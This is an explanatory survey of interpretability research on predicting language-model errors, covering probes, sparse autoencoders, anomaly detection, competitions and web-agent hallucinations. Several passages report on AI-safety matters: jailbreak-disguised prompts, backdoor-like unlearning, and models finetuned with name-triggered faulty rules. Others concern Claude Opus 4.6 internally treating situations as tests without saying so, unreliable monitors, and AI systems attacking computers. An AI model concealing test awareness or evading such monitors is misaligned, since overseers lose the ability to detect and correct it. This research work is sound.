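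### Results on five tasks

The table shows how well several methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the price task. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Value probing trains a classifier to read the value of the variable, and treats an answer as doubtful when the classifier's confidence is low.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices with £ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's confidence in the first tokens of its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
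| Correctness probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe on the activations that hold L and U | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The correctness probes did best on dollar prices but much worse when the currency symbol changed. This was true even of the probe that used the activations for L and U, so finding the right place in the network wasn't enough. Counterfactual simulation also tests whether the variable still has its usual effect on the answer, which probably explains most of its advantage. However, the result depends on extracting a clear yes or no from Llama's reply. A version that compared only the first tokens of the reply scored 0.624 with £, no better than the last-token probe.

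The other four tasks were to pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. The researchers tested two shifts for each task. For example, they replaced American names with Chinese ones, and added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions that read "The correct answer is A". Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, which used either the model's confidence or probes on activations chosen without regard to their causal role.

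The city task shows how the methods compare as errors become more common. The prompt contained two example cities from one country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and both counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of that confidence score fell to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

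The method was less useful for ordinary MMLU questions, where it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. The causal model for this task covers only how Llama selects one of the listed options, not how it works out the answer to a question about algebra or international law.

### What the method requires

Researchers must know the right algorithm before they can look for its variables. In the price task, anyone who knows the algorithm can calculate the answer, so predicting the model's errors is almost unnecessary. The city task is a better example of a practical use, because researchers need to know that Llama retrieves a country and then writes its name, but not which country is correct.

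The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, not which error the model will make. For a city in Peru, a low score wouldn't show whether Llama had answered Suriname or Chile. The method can't list difficult inputs in advance either, because it needs the model's activations and answer for each one.

The method will probably miss some errors. Suppose Llama wrongly computes L as false for the £8 item, then uses that value normally and answers no. If the researchers infer the expected value of L from Llama's own answer, copying it into familiar questions will have the expected effect, and the wrong answer will receive a high score. They could infer the value from the question instead, but then they would already know the right answer. The method should therefore work best when an unfamiliar input prevents the model from forming a clear value.

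The choice of variable also affects how well a model's internals predict errors. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so a useful predictor has to measure a step that sometimes fails.

The AUROCs may also make the predictions look more useful than they would be in practice, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With £ prices, only about 90 in 1,000 answers are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.856, a typical threshold might flag 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. That is 72 wrong answers and about 228 right ones, so about three quarters of the warnings would be false alarms. The OOD results also all come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

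### Encoding a quantity without using it

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In July 2026, Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested a similar idea on networks that predict physical systems. One network received a pendulum's angle θ and speed ω and predicted their values a moment later. A frictionless pendulum conserves its energy, which for a unit mass and length is

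E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. A probe could read the energy almost perfectly from the network's activations. To see whether the network used it, the researchers performed an interchange intervention along the probe's direction, replacing the energy value with that of another state. The change in the network's prediction had a correlation of only −0.01 with the change in energy. This makes sense, because the angle and speed already determine what the pendulum will do next. They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters.

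They then compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant conserved quantity perfectly from all twelve, so it couldn't distinguish them. Six models were only 14% accurate on OOD inputs and the other six were 100% accurate. To separate them, Liao and Cao used a measure they call the deployment gap:

gap = τ(output that depends on the quantity) − τ(the model's own next-state prediction)

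τ is the correlation between the change in the quantity and the resulting change in the output. The gap was about −0.13 for the models that failed and 0.66 for those that generalised. The gap's correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the models form two tight clusters. It is close to a single comparison between two groups, and any other property that differed between them would produce a similar figure. Liao and Cao also give few details of the task or of how the two groups came to differ. A more convincing test would include models that rely on the shortcut to varying degrees and predict the accuracy of each.

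The gap's meaning is also unclear. For the pendulum, a large gap indicates that the network encodes the pendulum's energy without using it, but among the twelve models a large gap is supposed to identify those that use the quantity. A low τ can also be misleading if a network stores several copies of the same information. In a pendulum network trained on an energy-related target, widening the network from 16 to 64 units lowered τ from 0.70 to 0.19, although the probe worked equally well. The researchers attribute the fall to redundant copies that the intervention left in place. The experiment still clearly shows probes failing to distinguish models that behave very differently, but it doesn't establish the gap as a general predictor.

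### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without being told what to look for, so they might avoid the need to know the algorithm. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features remain reliable when the data change, using the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier that uses only a few interpretable features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

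The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, and turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution set used different collections, jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

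The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the OOD set. A classifier based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the OOD set. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activations, by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on OOD ones. Harmful intent may also be too complex to express with a few features. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as clearly as the intended concept, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't stop it from relying on those patterns.

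The SAEs did help find one such pattern. A feature for question marks separated the two training collections well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and these corrections probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached similar conclusions. SAEs occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. After these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs.

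Their results are evidence against the idea that interpretable features are automatically robust. They don't contradict Huang and colleagues, who selected variables by intervening on them, whereas the SAE classifiers used features that correlated with the labels. The targets also differ, since harmful intent is a property of the prompt, while correctness depends on what the model does with it. That may be why a linear probe generalised almost perfectly in one study and poorly in the other. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could choose SAE features by their causal effect on Llama's answers to questions in dollars, then use them to predict its errors on questions in pounds.

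### Answers produced for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal to flag outputs that a model produces for a different reason than usual, even if nobody can describe either reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

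Let f(x) be some property of the model's output for input x, such as the probability that the diamond appears on camera. The researchers first explain why f varies over a set of trusted examples. For a new input x*, they then ask how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f over the trusted examples

the same explanation accounts for. If f is 0.95 for the new input and averages 0.60, the difference is 0.35. An explanation that accounts for 0.33 of it suggests that the usual mechanism is at work. One that accounts for only 0.05 would be a reason to flag the output.

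This differs from looking for unusual inputs. Suresh and colleagues' energy score rises when an input's activations look unfamiliar, but a model may process an unfamiliar input normally, or process an ordinary input in an abnormal way. In one of ARC's examples, a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model might lack the correct answer, or it might have it and represent the character as ignorant. A detector given examples of only one of these cases should flag the other.

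The main obstacle is that nobody has adequately defined an explanation for this purpose, and ARC accepts that finding explanations for large models may be impossible. Eric Neyman's talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes one possible procedure. It finds features of the activations that explain why a model performs well on known data, then checks whether those features alone predict its good performance on a new input, and flags the input if they don't.

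### Detectors tested on quirky models

Practical tests have used simpler statistics. EleutherAI, a research group, finetuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. Detectors that had learned only from easy Alice questions then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with new names.

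One of the best detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new activation vector x and the trusted ones:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an activation 3 units from the average is one standard deviation away in the first direction and six in the second. The distance is therefore large when an activation differs in a way that trusted activations rarely do.

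EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.87 for this detector on Mistral 7B. The detector scored at least 0.988 on most datasets but was unreliable on science questions, sentiment judgements and questions about whether one sentence implies another. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test examples averaged 0.94.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that the same detector averaged only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and that none of the many detectors tested worked across all models and tasks. Some failures had ordinary causes, such as imbalanced data. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal test questions looked unusual. But the detectors also did poorly on sentiment and city populations, even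 though Llama had learned the faulty rules for both.

It is unclear whether the successful detectors respond to the faulty rule or only to the name. In the original version of the task, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising Alice. Adding more names made detection harder on most datasets, as Johnston and colleagues had suspected. The detector that averaged 0.94 on Mistral still scored 0.93 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, which is encouraging because the output alone can't reveal the anomaly there. However, the model has to recognise which group a name belongs to before it can apply the rule, and the detector may be picking up that recognition instead of the rule. Researchers could test this by copying only the activations for the name type between prompts and checking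 whether the detector's score and the model's method change together.

EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images. It distinguished them from ordinary images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist adversarial attacks. EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could design images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

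Even a perfect mechanistic anomaly detector would miss many of the errors that confused models make. When a network applies a shortcut, or extends a linear trend beyond its training range, its usual mechanism produces the error, so there is no unusual mechanism to detect. Such detectors are better suited to cases where an unfamiliar input makes a model switch to a different mechanism.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

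The researchers in the studies above chose their own tasks and, in several cases, already knew the mechanisms. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, held in 2026, that tests prediction on harder problems that entrants can't see in advance. Each case consists of a mathematics problem at national or international olympiad level, a language model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. The entrant's program must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

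Mathematicians wrote a template for each problem, with code that calculates the answer for different inputs, so the organisers can generate many versions with known answers. In one problem about a triangle, the side lengths can vary. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typing errors, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

In early tests on selected problems, rewording one lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. Making a problem unsolvable lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 100% to 10%.

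The organisers also tested two simple predictors on a sample of cases, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would be 50% accurate. A probe on the last token of the problem was 58% accurate, but this varied by about 8 percentage points across parts of the data, so the probe may be little better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning was 69% accurate, varying by about 10 points.

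The plan was to use 150 problems for training and 30 hidden ones for the final test. With at least eight models, that gives about 240 test cases. If the cases were independent, a method with 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but the true margin is larger because many cases share a problem. Small differences between the leading entries will therefore be weak evidence that one method is better than another.

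A winning entry also won't necessarily show that interpretability works, because the rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics that don't require understanding the model's internals. The uncertainty classifier already outperforms the probe. A better test of interpretability will be to compare the best method that uses a mechanism with the best one that doesn't, especially on types of change absent from both methods' training data.

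Entries to the competition were due by 25 October 2026 and the workshop is scheduled for 11 December, according to the competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. Štefánik and colleagues had planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, but as of 5 December the organisers don't appear to have released any results.

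## What would show that a mechanism is understood

A program can predict a model's errors without a correct account of why they happen. Five tests together would be good evidence for such an account, though a wrong account can pass any one of them. Intervening on the proposed mechanism should change the error as the account predicts. The account should forecast errors on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. It should do better than rival explanations and random baselines. A repair aimed at the mechanism should remove the error without the broad effects of retraining. Finally, the account should hold in other models and in realistic tasks.

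### Interventions that change the error as predicted

If an explanation of an error is correct, changing the cause it identifies should change the error in a predictable way. For instance, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

However, an intervention can also create a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The left one is 1 when some property is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to the right one, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher takes the direction (1, 1)/√2 and copies the component along it from an input with the property, (1, 0), to one without it, (−1, 0). The result is

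(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The right number is now 1, so the output changes, and the researcher may conclude that the network uses the property.

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods which intervene on directions can produce illusions like this. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is partly about which explanations should count as illusions, but the example suggests a useful check. Researchers can test whether the altered activation resembles any that the network produces without intervention. In this example, (0, 1) does not.

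### Forecasts for new inputs

An explanation of confusion has to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and a good fit to familiar ones is little evidence that it does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small two-layer transformers. They trained the models on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and measured how well the models predicted the right closing bracket. The models' solution resembled a human-written algorithm for the task. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and an attention head in the second uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

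The head does this by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. To interpret such vectors, researchers often keep only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues found these directions from 1,000 training strings, then ran the model with the simplified vectors. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model differed from it considerably. With eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded.

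The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Suppose the component that separates odd from even depths has a typical size of 5, and the component that separates depth 9 from depth 11 has a typical size of 0.5. Dropping the smaller one preserves 25/25.25, or 99%, of the variance, but it makes depths 9 and 11 look identical, which does no harm until a string reaches depth 11.

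Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. When the researchers made the head put all its attention on its single best match, the simplified model agreed closely with the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. Anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles those strings. A simplified model that agrees with the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore won't necessarily agree with it on another.

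Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head, which seems to copy words from earlier in a function, 75% of the correct predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect fitting the simplification to more varied data to help sometimes, but not when an important feature accounts for little of the variance.

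Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation passes a version of this test, but a forecast can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, Li and colleagues' hierarchical heads predicted which models would follow the nested rule, although some of those heads worked against it. The error may also be easy to guess from the input alone. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters proposes checking whether the explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt.

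### Rival explanations and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for their number. If each spot has a 5% chance of a false match, testing a thousand spots will produce about fifty false matches.

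*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of result in neural networks. Its example uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance. The network had learned nothing, so it can't have had a mechanism for judging reviews.

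Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations but not necessarily the probe's success. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing. The right comparison is therefore the same probe on a randomised network. If a probe scored 85% on a trained model and 70% on random ones, only the 15-point difference could be due to the model's training.

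Such comparisons can take little compute, because researchers can shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or reset a single block of the network without retraining it. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic test. If the real network's score came from the same distribution as theirs, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest.

The paper also collects reports that other methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit searches, found plausible explanations in random networks. These reports show that the methods can produce an explanation where there is no mechanism, but not that any particular explanation of a trained network is false. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is also a weak test, because two incompatible explanations may both pass it.

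To make this precise, the paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. A question q might be what the network would output if a certain activation were zero. The explanation's error is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the answers are. The questions identify an explanation only if it alone has the lowest L, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

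Suppose two units each receive a copy of the same signal, and the network outputs yes if either is active. One researcher claims that unit 1 is the mechanism, removes everything else and finds that the network still works. Another does the same with unit 2. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so neither simplicity nor more data of the same kind can decide between them. Removing the units separately and then together would show that each is sufficient, which neither researcher had claimed. Where no available experiment settles the matter, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of whichever one the method found.

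This test misleads when the rival explanations are too weak. Researchers choose the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, and can choose them to favour the explanation they prefer. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this and recommends only that researchers report their choices. An explanation of confusion should at least be compared with explanations based on the input's length, wording and subject, which often predict errors without reference to the network's internals.

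### Repairs aimed at the mechanism

If a particular mechanism causes an error, correcting it should remove the error and change little else. Ordinary finetuning rarely provides such evidence because it changes so much. When Suresh and colleagues finetuned on bad transcripts, for instance, answers about clean passages improved almost as much as answers about the transcripts.

A repair can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied language models that developers had altered to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The altered models scored lower on a test of that knowledge, but when Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons, most of the methods appeared to have left the knowledge in place. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour on certain inputs.

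The same could happen with a model that invents facts. Steering it to reply "I don't know" might leave the false association intact, and the error could return when someone words the question differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. A repair based on that feature might work only in conversations.

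A fair test would therefore count both the errors a repair fixes and the correct answers it breaks, in several formats. It would also compare the repair with finetuning that removes the same number of errors. If both have the same side effects, the repair's success is weak evidence about the mechanism.

### A trial on web agents

An explanation may depend on details of one model or one kind of prompt. Most successful mechanistic explanations concern short prompts that researchers designed for the purpose. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried the usual methods on a messier problem. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it carried out tasks on live websites.

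At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Of 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinated, and many of these involved a nonexistent element with a name like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The model seems to have followed a strategy that would make sense on a different website.

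The methods partly explained the hallucinated actions. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished hallucinated actions from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction at layer 17 corrected up to 85% of hallucinated actions and turned 7% of valid ones into hallucinations. In 1,000 typical actions, that would cut hallucinations from 326 to about 96. The direction therefore affects the error, but steering may just make the model copy from the list more often, because an action counts as valid if it is on the list, even if it does nothing for the task.

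Aghzal and colleagues were much less successful at finding the components responsible. The best of many combinations strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP layers. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations but broke 2.4% of the valid actions, so the number of hallucinated actions would fall only from 326 to about 313. Disturbing single components produced errors of a different kind. Amplifying one MLP layer, for example, made the model write a meaningless string of characters instead of naming a plausible but nonexistent element. An explanation that blamed that layer for the hallucinations would wrongly pass the intervention test if errors of any kind counted.

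The researchers also couldn't say what in the prompt caused the hallucinations. Corrupting the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" far more than corrupting the task description did, so the list matters, but they couldn't tell which of its properties were responsible. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could take it from its record of past actions. In those steps, corrupting the list made no difference. The researchers tried to create matched pairs of prompts by deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen. This caused a hallucination only 38% of the time, and the two runs then led to different pages, so they were no longer comparable.

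The most damaging result came when the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format. The probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, although this change should hardly matter. The direction evidently reflected the format as well as the hallucination. An existing SAE didn't help either, since the features that best separated the two kinds of action mostly promoted unrelated words.

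This result covers one fairly small model and one type of error, so it doesn't show that mechanistic methods fail on agents in general. A realistic task also changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which assumption failed. An explanation that doesn't transfer may still be correct for the model in which researchers found it. Friedman and colleagues mention that even small networks trained on the same arithmetic task can learn qualitatively different algorithms. Agreement between models can also be misleading, because models with similar training data may make the same mistake through different mechanisms.

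### Real causes or accurate predictions

Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to achieve, and the tests don't settle this. Some think that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that understanding the network means finding it. Others are satisfied with a description that lets people predict and control the network, whether or not it is the only true one.

The best argument for requiring real causes is that correlations are most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, where people need the explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares a fix that nobody understands to changing a program's settings until it runs. Such a fix may work for a while, but nobody can tell when it will stop. In the web agents, for example, the probe's direction predicted and corrected errors until the list had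 a different format. A researcher who knew what the direction represented might have foreseen the problem.

The best argument on the other side is that the evidence may never single out one algorithm. In the network with two copies of a signal, there is no good answer to which unit is the real cause, and large networks probably contain many such redundancies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats explanations as models for a purpose. Once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, the network determines which explanations do best. The paper adds that people who want the true algorithm face the same problem, since they too need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

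For errors on unfamiliar inputs, the second position is more convincing if "predict" includes predicting the effects of interventions. An explanation that predicts errors but not what would prevent them is of little use for repairs, and gives little reason to trust its predictions when conditions change. An explanation that correctly predicts both, across many kinds of input, has identified causes in the sense that matters for a repair. Redundant networks may be unable to meet the further requirement of a unique algorithm.

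### Full mechanisms or nearer payoffs

The leading laboratories disagree about how far to pursue complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to this difficulty. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less than it used to. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers.

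The team has had more success translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a description could be useful to the second copy and still mislead a person. The researchers therefore checked their cases with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

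Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends working on a measurable task, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing more complex ones only when these fail. This guards against elaborate explanations that do no better than a simple baseline, though it could also favour predictors that work for unknown reasons.

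*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons to keep pursuing full mechanisms: they can distinguish between hypotheses that a model's outputs can't separate, and understanding them is more likely to yield knowledge that applies to future models very different from current ones. The essay also describes progress. A 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

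That comparison is too favorable to the newer work, because the researchers trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining existing ones. The essay's author admits this but expects the techniques to extend to ordinary models. The author also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest available measures of explanation. A reader commenting on the essay objects that full understanding is unattainable, since no person can hold all the detail that a large model has absorbed. The reader adds that backup components make even approximate arguments unreliable in practice.

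In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more optimistically that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed to consist almost entirely of neurons that each had several unrelated meanings. Researchers had attributed this to superposition, but Cammarata instead points to the architecture and weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data.

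Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and being able to describe a neuron easily doesn't yet explain an error. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. testingthewaters replies to Goodfire that the result depends on which texts the researchers used, and suggests repeating the work on gibberish, glitch tokens and jailbreaks. Researchers could then test directly whether neuron descriptions they wrote from ordinary text predict what the neurons do, and what the model answers, on inputs known to confuse it.
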